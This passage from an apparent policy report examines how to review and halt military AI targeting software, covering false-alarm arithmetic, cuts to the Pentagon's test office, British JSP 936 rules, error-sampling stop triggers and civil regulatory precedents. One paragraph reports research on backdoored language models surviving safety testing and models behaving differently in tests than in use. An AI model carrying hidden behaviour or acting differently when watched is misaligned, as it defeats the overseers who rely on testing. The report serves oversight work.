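The arithmetic is the same as for the launcher detector that scanned 100,000 vehicles. Among 10,000 objects, the classifier raises 95 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so an officer who accepted every alarm would be right only about 16 per cent of the time. A supplier could still truthfully call this classifier 95 per cent accurate.

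| Share of objects that are targets | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95 per cent |
| 1 in 10 | 68 per cent |
| 1 in 100 | 16 per cent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 per cent |

Developers often have good reason to test on a collection in which targets are common, since they would otherwise need a huge number of images to include enough targets. JSP 936 notes that rare classes may need over-representation in the data so that a model learns to recognise them, which is sound advice for training. But if half the objects in the test are targets, 95 per cent of the alarms will be right, and the team may promise commanders the same performance in a place where only 16 per cent of alarms would be right. Reviewers should recalculate the result for the mix of objects that the unit will meet.

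If a second sensor checks the 590 flagged objects with the same accuracy as the first, and its errors are independent of the first sensor's, it will confirm about 90 of the targets and 25 of the false alarms. The share of flagged objects that are real targets then rises from 16 to 78 per cent. But if both sensors misclassify the same kind of fuel tanker as a launcher, the second will confirm many of the first one's errors. Reviewers should look for shared causes of error before anyone relies on the higher figure.

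### When the enemy or the setting changes

Both calculations assume that the cases in the trial resemble the cases in war, and neither result holds once the enemy or the setting changes. If an enemy discovers a pattern of netting that hides launchers from the detector, the detector may miss nearly every launcher under such a net, and 3,000 error-free trials without the net give no information about that. Alarms also become less reliable. If camouflage cuts sensitivity to 50 per cent, and decoys and unfamiliar vehicles cut specificity to 90 per cent, the classifier finds 50 of the 100 targets and raises 990 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in twenty is correct.

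Random trials measure how often a system fails in familiar conditions, while an adversarial search finds conditions in which it fails badly. The search does not produce an error rate, because reviewers choose the cases for their difficulty. A useful report presents both sets of results separately.

Using a model in a new place can have the same effect, even without enemy interference. ARI, an American AI policy group, says, for example, that a model trained on overhead imagery of Houston would not perform well over Russia or Germany because the landscapes differ. It adds that neither the operator nor the system can be relied on to notice such errors as they happen. The group wants Congress to require suppliers to demonstrate robustness, among other qualities, before the Pentagon awards a contract. Each supplier would also have to provide a standard document listing its tests, representative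 training data, known failures and suitable uses. This would give reviewers much of what they need at the right time. But the supplier has an interest in keeping the list of known failures short, so the document should only be the starting point for the review.

There is little public evidence on how military models perform in adversarial tests, and the Houston example is an illustration, not a measured result. The closest research concerns general language models. Rosen and Anderson-Samways cite simulated nuclear crises in which leading models showed a pronounced bias towards escalation when time was short. They also cite research suggesting that behaviour an attacker has hidden in a model can survive standard safety measures, including adversarial testing. Neither experiment provides an error rate for a targeting system, but the second means that a review cannot prove a model is free of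 problems just because it finds none. Models may also behave differently in tests and in use.

Reviewers have better studies to follow when they test the people who use the software. Kahn et al. and Holbrook et al. both gave participants advice that was sometimes wrong and counted how often they followed it. A military could run the same test with its own analysts, software and workload.

### What makes reviewers independent

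The reviewers' independence depends first on who appoints them. A programme manager can pick people known to be agreeable, so it is better for the official who will sign the approval to choose, because that official bears the consequences of missing a flaw. The programme should also have no power to replace a reviewer during the review.

A programme that pays for its own review can order a small one, and a reviewing company that hopes for another contract may soften its conclusions. The ministry or department could instead pay for reviews from a central fund and set the amount before anyone knows what the reviewers will find.

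Reviewers also need access to the raw data, the labelling instructions, the model and the results of failed tests. The team's own summary is a poor substitute because it will leave out whatever the team failed to notice. Talking to junior staff can be just as valuable, because image labellers often know which vehicles they could not tell apart.

The reviewers' report, including any dissent within the group, should reach the signatory unedited. An unclassified version should go to the legislature and, where possible, the public. Otherwise a programme can acknowledge an unfavourable report without acting on it.

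Finally, the programme must answer each finding. It can fix the problem, dispute the finding with evidence or ask the signatory to accept the risk. Suppose the reviewers find that the labelling instructions have no category for ambulances, and the team replies that analysts will recognise an ambulance when they see one. The reviewers can then ask for a trial to test whether analysts can do this at wartime speed. If the team declines, the signatory must decide in writing whether the team's assurance is enough.

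### The Pentagon's operational test office

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation comes closest to such a body in the United States. It oversees the testing of weapons in realistic conditions. Congress created it in 1983, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed its tests. By law it is independent and reports directly to the defence secretary and Congress, according to a letter published by Senator Warren's office (August 2026).

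Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the office to shrink in May 2025. His memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), limited it to 15 military staff and 30 civilian posts, at most one of them at senior executive level. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office previously had 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled. Hegseth wrote that the office did redundant work that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected to save $300 million a year.

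A year later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Breaking Defense reports that some programmes left the list because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, and others because the office decided they no longer needed oversight.

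The shorter list did not make up for the loss of staff. GAO's breakdown by unit, which starts from a lower total than 126, shows 89 civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. On those figures, there were about three programmes for each civilian post before the cuts, nearly six just after them and about four by January. This is a crude measure because it leaves out military staff and contractors.

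The office also lost some of the other things that independent reviewers need:

- **Expertise.** Staff told GAO that they had taken on programmes in fields they did not know. Breaking Defense mentions a gap in electronic warfare, the field that deals with jamming and deceiving sensors.
- **Data.** A contractor, the Institute for Defense Analyses, managed the office's test data. When the Pentagon halted its support contract, staff had difficulty getting at the data for about two months.
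- **Secure rooms.** The office lost some of the workspace in which staff could handle classified information.
- **Rank.** The office lost its senior executive deputy directors. According to Senator Warren's office, which quotes the GAO report, these posts had put it "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapon programmes.

Much of GAO's evidence comes from the office's own staff, who had lost colleagues to the cuts and had reason to dislike them. GAO also did not identify a faulty weapon that had reached troops because of the cuts. But a year is too short for many such failures to appear, and the loss of posts, data and rooms is not a matter of opinion.

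Congress has tried to protect the office's funding. Capaccio reports in *US lawmakers boost key Pentagon test office slashed by Hegseth* that Congress provided $336 million for Pentagon test activities in fiscal year 2026, about $18 million more than the White House had requested. Congressional negotiators also told Hegseth to explain how the Pentagon would still meet its requirements for independent testing. The 2026 defence act requires the secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's duties.

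The next request was nevertheless much smaller. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), a budget document under the Pentagon's new name, lists a fiscal year 2027 request of $112 million for the whole operational test account, of which the office is only a part. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, who wrote the August letter, argue that the Pentagon is not meeting the new requirement and say that by May it had not given lawmakers the analysis they had demanded of the cuts.

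The office has also removed all of its public reports from its website, according to Terrill (2026) in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*. Warren and Norcross call this contrary to the intent of Congress. The law they quote requires the director to give Congress an unclassified version of any restricted report, but that passage does not mention a website. A right to publish should therefore specify where and by when, or the reviewers can lose it without any change in the law.

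Even at full strength, the office would not have provided the review described here, because it mainly oversees tests of weapons that already exist, and many programmes fall outside its oversight. By February 2026 it was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 efforts on the middle tier route for rapid prototyping and fielding, according to Senator Warren's office. Staff told GAO that the services might use that route to avoid some tests. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the testing office needs an explicit duty to oversee such programmes.

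An earlier GAO report, from December 2025, found that Pentagon policies did not fully reflect good testing practice, such as involving testers early. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities*, a Military.com article, reports that the Pentagon agreed with seven of the GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. Warren and Norcross wrote that the Pentagon had not addressed any of them by August 2026.

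### The section 1533 team and British assurance

Under section 1533 of the 2026 defence act, the Cross-Functional Team for Artificial Intelligence Model Assessment and Oversight will write the Pentagon's framework for assessing AI models. A shared framework would make it harder for programmes to design tests they are sure to pass, and could set standards such as the number of trials required for a given error limit. It could also require teams to report what share of alarms are correct on a realistic mix of targets.

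If programmes use the framework to assess their own models, their results will be easier to compare but won't be independent. A model can also pass a general assessment and still be unsuitable for a particular targeting cell, as the classifier example shows. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend more funding for tests of AI that contributes to decisions to use force, including before the framework is complete. The operational test office would be well suited to run these tests if it had the staff.

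In Britain, JSP 936 recommends an "Independent Ethics Assurance mechanism" and an ethics manager for large projects, projects with significant ethical risk from AI, and teams that regularly produce AI. The recommendation covers decision support and applies while a project is still under way. However, the document uses the word "should", which in its terms means good practice, not a requirement. It does not specify who appoints or pays the assurance providers, or whether a project must answer them. The ethics manager may already hold another post in the organisation, such as safety manager, if that person is competent and independent enough.

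The UK Ministry of Defence is stricter about data. Teams must keep separate datasets for training, their own tests and verification, and a separate team uses the verification set to check the model. Where possible, they should also collect the verification data separately. Separate collection prevents a common error, in which a model seems to perform well because the test images came from the same flights as the training images. These arrangements do not require the verification team to question the project's purpose. The ministry could turn them into an adversarial review by making the independent assurance compulsory for any system that directly informs a lethal decision, and by giving the verification team a say in the test plan before development.

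### Clearance, skill and time

Outsiders may lack the clearance to see targeting data, which is a good reason to keep a standing group of cleared reviewers from test organisations, government laboratories and other services, instead of looking for people when a proposal arrives. Reviewers can also do part of the work with less sensitive material, checking labelling instructions, error limits and false-alarm calculations without knowing where any real target is. Cleared reviewers also need secure rooms, and the test office has too few.

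Commercial secrecy can obstruct review just as much. A supplier may refuse to reveal its training data to reviewers who might later work for a competitor. JSP 936 recommends considering access to data and algorithms, as well as the finished model, when drawing up contracts. A buyer has the most power to insist on this access before it signs the contract. If the supplier still refuses, the reviewers should report what they could not examine, and the signatory should treat the gap as a finding.

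Skilled reviewers are hard to find because militaries are short of people who understand both machine learning and its responsible use. JSP 936 noted in 2024 that the ministry had no set competency profiles for roles specific to AI. It requires teams that lack competence to get outside help, partly so that the ministry's own staff can learn. Many outsiders with the right skills work for companies that sell AI to the military, so the ministry would have to exclude anyone with a stake in the programme or in a rival product.

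Not every reviewer has to be an expert in machine learning. A small group could include a machine learning engineer, a statistician, an experienced targeting analyst and a specialist in enemy deception. The analyst is more likely than the engineer to notice if the labels omit ambulances, and the deception specialist will know what a convincing decoy costs.

A department can also measure how good its reviewers are. Suppose an official plants ten flaws in a proposal, and the reviewers find six of them along with 12 genuine ones. If genuine flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, the proposal had about 20 genuine flaws, and the reviewers missed about eight. The estimate is probably too low, because people tend to plant flaws they already know how to recognise. Even so, reviewers who found only one of the ten planted flaws would clearly need help.

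The objection about time is stronger. Former senior officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*) that the cuts to the test office could speed up fielding but risked losing independent oversight. A review before development need not take long, because reviewers have only a plan to examine. The later trials take more work. If two people each spend two minutes confirming the correct label for each of 3,000 vehicles, the work takes 200 hours, or five working weeks for one person. Collecting suitable images may take much longer, particularly at night or in bad weather.

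Reviewers can reuse some of this work for the next model, which would help the Pentagon meet its aim of deploying new commercial models within 30 days. They should replace some of the cases each time and keep the cases hidden from developers, who might otherwise tune a model to the test. Early review may also save time overall. GAO's December 2025 report linked delays in weapons programmes partly to problems with testing, and recommended involving testers earlier to deliver sooner. Its evidence came largely from the practices of leading companies, so the saving for targeting software is plausible but unproven.

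In an urgent operation, a department could narrow the review to one region, one sensor and a few types of target. The approval should then cover only those conditions, and the programme should need a further review before anyone uses the system outside them.

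## Stop-and-escalate rules

Stop-and-escalate rules are meant for systems that begin to fail between approvals and reviews. Britain has one for military AI. The United States has one for weapons during an attack and another, set by Congress, for the cost of major weapons. Only the British rule covers software that recommends targets, and it is the vaguest of the three.

### The five parts of a rule

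A stop-and-escalate rule needs five parts: a trigger, someone authorized to stop the work, a definition of what stops, someone who decides whether to restart, and the evidence required to restart. The table lists these parts for the launcher detector.

| Part | Possible answer for the detector | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 6 or more serious errors in 200 checked outputs | The team argues about how bad is too bad |
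| Who may stop the work | The head of testing, or any analyst for the outputs they handle | Everyone waits for somebody more senior |
| What stops | New flags, and flags already in target files | Old errors go on to the next stage |
| Who decides on restarting | The official who signed the approval | The programme clears itself |
| Evidence for restarting | A known cause and a fresh set of outputs within the limit | A promise that the fault is fixed |

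Stopping the system should require less authority than restarting it. An analyst who sees the detector flag an ambulance knows enough to stop using its flags, and an unnecessary hour's pause usually does little damage. Deciding that the fault has gone takes more knowledge, and both the programme manager and the commander who relies on the detector would like to believe that it has. The official who signed the approval is a better choice to authorise a restart, because the errors suggest that the approval relied on a false assumption.

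### Stopping a project, a system or an attack

Halting development mostly delays the project and adds expense. Engineers can keep looking for the cause of the problem while the team stops buying labelled images and postpones the next approval, and no unit loses a tool it depends on.

Withdrawing a fielded system is harder, partly because its outputs may remain in use afterward. American staff planning air strikes start work on targets up to three days before the aircraft fly. If a headquarters switches off a faulty detector on Tuesday, vehicles it flagged on Monday may still be in Wednesday's orders. The rule should therefore also cover past outputs, which staff can recall only if they know which targets depended on which version of the model. Lugo and Davis noted that American guidance does not require the release records needed for this.

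A withdrawal can also be partial. The UK Ministry of Defence suggests limiting AI by place, time or function to contain its risks, and a headquarters could limit a stop in the same way. For example, it might stop using the detector in towns but keep using it in open desert. The US Navy similarly restricts how deep a submarine may dive if its safety certification has lapsed.

An operator may have only seconds to stop an attack, with no time to consult anyone. Operators could correctly stop many attacks while the underlying fault remained, so somebody has to count the stopped attacks and report them to the people who can halt the programme.

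### Paragraph 91 of JSP 936

Under paragraph 91 of Britain's JSP 936, work on an AI system, or its use, "must be halted in a safe manner" if the system presents unacceptable ethical risks, and may resume once people can manage those risks well enough. The paragraph defines such risks as significant negative impacts that are imminent, severe harms that are occurring, or catastrophic risks that are present. For example, a system that behaves outside acceptable bounds in operation must come out of use until someone has reviewed it "at the appropriate level".

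| Part | What paragraph 91 fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Three kinds of unacceptable risk | Any number, and who sets the acceptable bounds |
| Who may stop the work | Nothing | Whether an analyst or tester may do it, or only a senior officer |
| What stops | Deployment or development | Past outputs, and the meaning of "a safe manner" |
| Who decides on restarting | There must be a review, at least for a system in operation | Which level is appropriate |
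| Evidence for restarting | The risks "can be sufficiently managed" | Whether this takes a test or only a plan |

The rule is compulsory and applies during development, which makes it stronger than anything in the American directive. Its biggest gap is the second row. The rule is written in the passive voice, so it gives nobody in particular the duty to halt anything.

The trigger also works poorly early in development. Suppose a detector in a laboratory keeps labelling ambulances as military lorries. No harm is occurring or imminent, because no unit has the detector yet. The team could reasonably conclude that paragraph 91 does not apply until the system is close to use, when the fault will be more expensive to correct.

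The ministry could fill one gap with its own table of risk ratings, under which critical and severe risks go to the second permanent secretary. Those ratings assume that the safeguards are effective, and a failure serious enough to stop the work is good evidence that one was not. The team should therefore recalculate the rating without that safeguard before using the table.

The UK Ministry of Defence also has a risk toolkit that includes a log of ethical risks and planned safeguards. Its AI ethics advisory panel discussed whether the whole team or one person should update the log (*AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes*, September 2024). One person is better for a stop rule, because someone has to notice when an entry crosses a limit.

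### The American rule for a single attack

Directive 3000.09 requires the weapons it covers to complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that the commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input", as quoted by the Congressional Research Service.

This requirement is more precise than paragraph 91. Designers can program the limit that triggers the halt, the weapon halts itself, the halt applies to one engagement, and the operator decides whether to continue. But the requirement does not specify what evidence the operator must check before continuing, and an operator who has ten seconds and a warning on a screen may press "continue" out of habit.

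The requirement also applies to each attack separately. A loitering drone that prompts its operator for input on forty flights out of fifty complies on every flight, and the requirement does not oblige anyone to halt the programme or tell the officials who approved the weapon.

Designers of software that recommends targets could adapt stop-and-escalate rules, even though the software has no engagement to end. A program could withhold a target nomination and refer the case to an analyst for investigation when its map is older than a set limit, or when the weather is worse than any in its tests. Section 1647 of *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), a U.S. Senate committee's defence bill, would require "a means for human intervention to disengage or deactivate" deployed systems that show unintended or illegal behaviour. The section covers AI capabilities as well as weapons, so it might apply to decision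 support. The quoted clause does not specify when someone must intervene.

### The Nunn-McCurdy law on cost overruns

In procurement, the closest model is a law about money. Congress passed the Nunn-McCurdy law in 1982 and named it after a senator and a representative. It compares the cost per unit of a major weapon with two baselines, the original estimate and the current approved one. These were the thresholds in January 2024, when the Air Force reported that its new nuclear missile, Sentinel, had crossed the higher one:

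| Type of breach | Growth over current baseline | Growth over original baseline | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | 15 per cent | 30 per cent | The service notifies Congress |
| Critical | 25 per cent | 50 per cent | The service notifies Congress, and the programme ends unless the defence secretary certifies it |

To save a programme after a critical breach, the secretary has to certify to Congress, within a 60-day period, that:

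- the programme is essential to national security
- no cheaper alternative would provide an acceptable capability
- the new cost estimate is reasonable
- the programme deserves the money more than those that will lose it
- its managers can control further costs.

In 2009 Congress made termination the default for major defence programmes whose costs grow past a critical threshold. If the Pentagon keeps such a programme, it must restructure it to deal with the causes of the cost growth, withdraw its latest milestone approval and grant a new one before most new contract work.

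The law specifies all five parts of a stop rule. Its trigger is a number, so no one has to be willing to declare a crisis. If the secretary does nothing, the programme ends, whereas an ordinary review can go on for months while work continues.

The Pentagon has ended only a handful of programmes after critical breaches, including a Navy missile defence system in 2001, an Army reconnaissance helicopter in 2008 and an Army vehicle radio in 2011. In 2011 GAO counted 74 breaches in 47 programmes since 1997, though not all were critical. The Pentagon certified Sentinel to continue in July 2024 at an estimated $141 billion, 81 per cent more than the earlier estimate, but withdrew its approval for formal development. Wolfe (2026) reports in *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says* that a new approval was close in December 2026, almost two and a half years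 later.

The law may still be useful despite the low number of terminations, because it may deter some overruns and it forces a review of the rest. But a copy of the law should drop the first test for certification, that the program is essential to national security, because it is too easy to pass. Almost any nuclear missile is essential to national security, and officials would surely say the same of a targeting system with 100,000 users. The test for restarting such a system should be whether its errors are back within the limit, regardless of its importance.

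The second baseline is worth copying. Congress added it in 2006 because programmes had been avoiding breaches by resetting the current baseline. A targeting team could do the same by raising its tolerable error rate after each bad result, so the first approval should set that rate permanently.

### A trigger of six errors in 200

The Pentagon will know a system's error rate only if someone checks the outputs. Suppose officials consider a 1 per cent rate of serious errors tolerable and a 4 per cent rate unacceptable. The approval has already defined a serious error, for example a civilian building nominated as a military target. Testers draw 200 outputs at random, compare them with reliable information, and must stop the work if 6 or more contain a serious error.

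If each output has the same independent chance p of a serious error, the chance of exactly k errors in 200 outputs is C(200, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(200 − k), where C(200, k) is the number of ways to choose k outputs from 200. The chance that work continues is the sum of these values for k = 0 to 5. If the true error rate is 1 per cent, that chance is 98.4 per cent, so the rule wrongly stops work about 1.6 per cent of the time. If the true rate is 4 per cent, the chance that work continues is about 19 per cent, so the rule detects the problem about 81 per cent of the time.

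| Stop at this many errors | Chance of a wrong stop (true rate 1 per cent) | Chance of a correct stop (true rate 4 per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 per cent | 99 per cent |
| 4 | 14 per cent | 96 per cent |
| 5 | 5 per cent | 90 per cent |
| 6 | 1.6 per cent | 81 per cent |
| 8 | 0.1 per cent | 55 per cent |

With a lower threshold, testers miss fewer bad systems but stop more good ones. Lowering it from 6 to 4 raises the chance of catching the bad system from 81 to 96 per cent, but makes testers almost nine times as likely to stop a good one.

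The right threshold for stopping depends on the harm from stopping needlessly and the harm from failing to stop. If the system produces 2,000 outputs a week, a serious error rate of 4 per cent instead of 1 per cent adds about 60 serious errors each week, about 54 of them in outputs that the testers did not sample. For software that nominates buildings as targets, a needless stop slows work for a few days, which favours a low threshold. For software that warns of incoming missiles, a needless stop can kill people, so a higher threshold may be right.

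Officials also have to consider how often testers repeat the check. If testers draw a new batch every week for a year, a tolerable system has a 57 per cent chance of at least one wrong stop at a threshold of 6, but only about 5 per cent at a threshold of 8. The higher threshold would still give a 91 per cent chance of stopping the bad system within three weeks. By then, the bad system would have made about 180 serious errors more than a tolerable one.

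A larger sample makes both mistakes less likely. If testers check 400 outputs and stop the programme at 10 errors, the chance of a wrong stop falls to 0.8 per cent and the chance of a correct one rises to 96 per cent. A check of this size would also suit the decision to restart, which would require fewer than 10 errors in 400 fresh outputs. A tolerable system would almost always pass, while the bad one would pass only 4 per cent of the time. If two people spend two minutes each on every output, the check takes about 27 hours of work, so a wrong stop could be over within days.

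As in the test of error-free trials, the calculation fails if the outputs are near copies of one another. It also requires testers who can recognise errors.

### When nobody learns the truth about a target

If an aircraft destroys a lorry carrying flour on a remote road, the crew may record it as a military vehicle, and nobody may ever discover the mistake, whereas a strike on a school is hard to overlook. The explosion destroys much of the evidence, and the people who know what the lorry was carrying may be dead or on the other side of a front line. Missed targets are also hard to find, because staff rarely recheck vehicles that the detector ignored.

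The trigger depends on the errors that testers recognise, which may be far fewer than the errors that occur. If the true rate is 4 per cent but testers recognise only half the errors, they will record a rate of about 2 per cent, and the chance of reaching 6 errors in 200 outputs falls from 81 per cent to 21 per cent. If they recognise one error in four, the recorded rate is 1 per cent and the bad system looks the same as the tolerable one. Testers who check a nomination against the same outdated map that the software used will miss the errors caused by that map.

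One remedy is a second trigger, which applies when testers cannot establish the truth for more than, say, 20 of the 200 outputs. The work then stops or the team finds a better source of information. Testers can also mix in sites they already know well, such as a friendly base or a building an agent has visited, and check how the system labels them.

Investigations after strikes would supply some of the missing facts. The U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June, would set up an office under the defence secretary to coordinate investigations of civilian harm. It would also require autonomous weapons and AI systems, as far as practicable, to record target data, decision logic and operators' actions. An investigator who found that a strike had hit a clinic could then use these records to trace the mistake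 to a label, a map or a rushed approval.

Before development, reviewers can ask the team how it will learn whether a nomination was right. If the team has no answer, officials should not accept a numerical trigger as a safeguard, however low the threshold.

### Protecting the people who stop the work

With a threshold of six errors, about one check in 60 of a tolerable system will end in a wrong stop. If that stop damages the career of the analyst who counted the sixth error, the next analyst has a reason to classify an error as minor. Protection therefore has to cover people who stop the work in good faith and turn out to be wrong. A numerical trigger helps because the analyst applies a rule that senior officials have signed and doesn't have to accuse anyone of bad work.

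JSP 936 requires organisations to create a culture in which people of any rank feel safe discussing possible problems with an AI system. That should bring problems to light, but a right to discuss them is weaker than a right to stop work. Kelly's U.S. Senate bill is more specific and would let operators report concerns about a system's reliability, or the design of its displays and controls, "without fear of reprisal". Because the clause names only operators, it may not protect a supplier's engineer or an image labeller, who may notice a fault months before any operator does. To cover them, the Pentagon would have to write the same protection into its contracts.

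### Near misses and the incident repository

A near miss is an error that someone catches before it does harm. If an analyst removes a clinic from a target list, nobody is hurt, but the model may nominate another clinic next week to a colleague who has less time to review it. Near misses are easy to forget because the check worked, but they are usually more common than disasters, so they can reveal a fault before it kills anyone.

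Civil aviation deliberately collects reports of mistakes. In the United States, NASA has run a confidential reporting system since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers describe their own mistakes, NASA removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally imposes no penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. Few people would confess to the regulator, which can take away their licence, so it matters that NASA receives the reports instead.

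Kelly's bill would have the Pentagon create a central repository for incidents, modelled where practicable on aviation reporting. Staff would have to report any case in which AI selected a target against the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, "regardless of whether engagement was ultimately executed", which would include the clinic on the target list. The Pentagon would look for trends, share the lessons across the department and give the defence committees a classified briefing at least every six months.

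Other bills have taken up the idea. Liang reports that the Senate committee's defence bill incorporated substantial parts of Kelly's and would track near misses as well as failures. According to a description quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), it would include "a centralized incident reporting repository". MeriTalk reports that the House committee's version would set up a programme for AI incidents and vulnerabilities covering development, testing and operation. Another bill in the U.S. Congress would require notice to the Pentagon of certain AI behaviour, including previously undisclosed "unauthorized autonomous action". The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the defence bill negotiated by the two chambers on 8 December, and the form of any repository will depend on the text they finally pass.

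The House approach is more useful before development. A team that proposes a new detector could look up what went wrong while other teams were building theirs, and the reviewers could check whether the team had done so.

Kelly's bill does not tie a stop to any number of reports, which is probably wise. A unit that files thirty reports may have a worse system than a unit that files none, or it may be more honest about faults. If thirty reports led to a stop, people who wanted to keep the system would file fewer. Random checks are a better basis for deciding when to stop a system, and testers can use reports to decide where to look. A single report should still be enough for a stop when the fault would affect every target, for example if an update shifts all coordinates by 200 metres.

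### Stopping in wartime

The strongest objection to a stop is that it can lead to deaths. Without the detector, a headquarters may miss launchers that then fire on its troops or on a city. Civilians near the targets may suffer as well. In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the American government argued that automated functions for identifying and engaging targets can make strikes more accurate and reduce the risk to civilians. JSP 936 accepts that ethical risks may have to be weighed against military needs, and makes each organisation's senior officer for AI responsible for seeing that the risks of such trade-offs are identified and managed.

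When the new system stops, staff fall back on the method they used before it. That method also makes mistakes, so teams should compare its error rate with the new system's. JSP 936 requires teams replacing an existing approach to consider whether that approach's performance targets are still acceptable. Teams should also measure how well the old method actually performs before replacing it, because afterwards nobody may still be using it.

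Suppose the software nominates 300 targets a day with a 4 per cent rate of serious errors, while the older method nominates 30 a day with a 2 per cent rate. Returning to the older method cuts the expected serious errors from 12 a day to fewer than one, but it also cuts the sound nominations from 288 to about 29. The loss may be small for ammunition depots and bridges, which will still be there next week, but it could be very large for launchers that are about to fire. The headquarters could therefore stop using the software for fixed sites and keep using it for launchers, provided a second analyst checks every nomination.

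The older method also needs staff who can still use it. A force that has cut its targeting staff to the size of the Scarlet Dragon cell cannot quickly rebuild the larger staff it had before. Kelly's bill would require regular assessments of operators' skill in identifying targets manually. JSP 936 calls for training that includes cases where staff must fall back on other ways of working. The Senate committee's defence bill has a section on how AI affects the skills that troops retain.

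Old equipment also deteriorates. Because Sentinel is late, the Air Force must keep its Minuteman III missiles in service longer, and GAO has warned of the risks, according to *Sentinel ICBM program hit by software delays, Minuteman extension risks* (Scanlon, 2026). The equivalent for targeting software would be an old map database that nobody has updated since the new system arrived.

Some commanders will still need a system after it has been stopped, and a rule with no exceptions would probably be abandoned in the first emergency. The rule could let a commander authorise, in writing, continued use for a named purpose for up to 72 hours, as long as people check every output and the official who decides on restarting is told immediately. This exception will become routine if there is no workable fallback, so the concept approval should specify how many trained people the fallback needs, how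 often they will practise and who will pay for them.

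## How safety-critical industries are regulated, and what would carry over

Civilian regulators already require applicants to plan for failure and show their evidence before some kinds of work can begin. The United States applies such rules to nuclear plants, medical devices, civil aircraft and research on dangerous pathogens, and the US Navy applies similar rules to its own submarines through its SUBSAFE programme. The five regimes differ in what needs approval before work starts, who decides, what evidence they require and who can stop the work. All five have failed at some point, and a military can learn as much from those failures as from the rules.

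### Nuclear plants

A company may not build a nuclear power plant in the United States without approval from the NRC, the federal nuclear regulator. Under the older of the NRC's two main licensing routes, the company needs one approval to build the plant and another to operate it. A newer rule, eCFR's *Contents of applications for construction permits; technical information*, requires a preliminary safety analysis of the whole facility. The analysis must be detailed enough for the NRC to settle the safety questions that cannot wait until after construction.

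Under the older route's permit rule, *Issuance of construction permits* (FindLaw), the regulator can allow construction before the design is finished if the company has a research programme to resolve the open safety questions in time. The plant still cannot operate until the regulator finds that the final design gives "reasonable assurance" of public safety. A concept approval for targeting software could work the same way. It would list the open questions, such as whether analysts can catch planted errors, and name the test that would answer each one.

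A company can also ask to start limited work, such as foundations, before it has a full permit. Another rule in the eCFR requires the company to submit a redress plan in case the regulator later revokes permission. American and British rules for targeting prototypes require nothing comparable, which is one reason prototypes are hard to withdraw. A redress plan for a prototype would set out how staff would close its accounts, trace its outputs in target files and return to the older method.

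The NRC can also shut down a plant that is already running. In 1987 it closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty.

The best-known American failure came in March 1979, when a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant and part of the reactor core melted. A light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve, but the operators thought it meant the valve was closed. A presidential commission found that the industry and the regulator had concentrated on equipment and neglected the people who ran it. A similar valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant 18 months earlier, but nobody had clearly warned the Three Mile Island operators. A targeting display can mislead in the same way if it shows only that a check has run and an officer assumes the target has passed.

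### Medical devices

Before a company tests a significant-risk medical device on people, it needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and from an ethics board at the institution running the trial. The company submits its laboratory and animal results with a plan for the trial, and the FDA has 30 days to object.

The trial rules also include a complete stop-and-escalate procedure. If the company decides that an unexpected effect puts patients at unreasonable risk, it must end the affected trials within five working days, and no later than 15 working days after first hearing about the effect. It cannot resume a trial of a significant-risk device until both the FDA and the ethics board agree. The weak point is that the company judges what is unreasonable, although the FDA and the board can also stop a trial.

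The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how a company can agree with the FDA in advance on changes to a machine learning device after approval. The company submits a plan describing the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what effects they could have. The FDA reviews the plan with the original application, and the company can then make those changes without applying again. The guidance also sets out which changes still need a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

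Developers could use such a plan to add new types of launcher to a missile launcher detector. The plan would list the types, set the number of test images for each and keep the original limit on false alarms. Any update that passed would go straight into service. Such a plan would not work for a commercial language model that the vendor replaces every few months, because the buyer cannot describe the changes in advance.

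Many medical devices never go through a clinical trial, because their makers only have to show that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. One of DePuy's metal ASR hip implants reached American patients this way. The company recalled its ASR hips in 2010, after surgeons had fitted about 93,000 worldwide and British data showed that roughly one in eight needed replacing within five years. A supplier of targeting software could similarly argue that its new model does the same job as the old one, but reviewers should still ask for test results.

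### Civil aircraft and the 737 MAX

An aircraft maker can start designing without permission. Early in the process, it agrees with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) which rules the design must meet and how it will prove compliance. It then needs approval before test flights and again before airlines can carry passengers. The standard of proof depends on the worst effect a failure could have. The tolerable failure rate is about one in 100,000 flight hours for a "major" effect, one in 10 million for a "hazardous" one and one in a billion for a "catastrophic" one.

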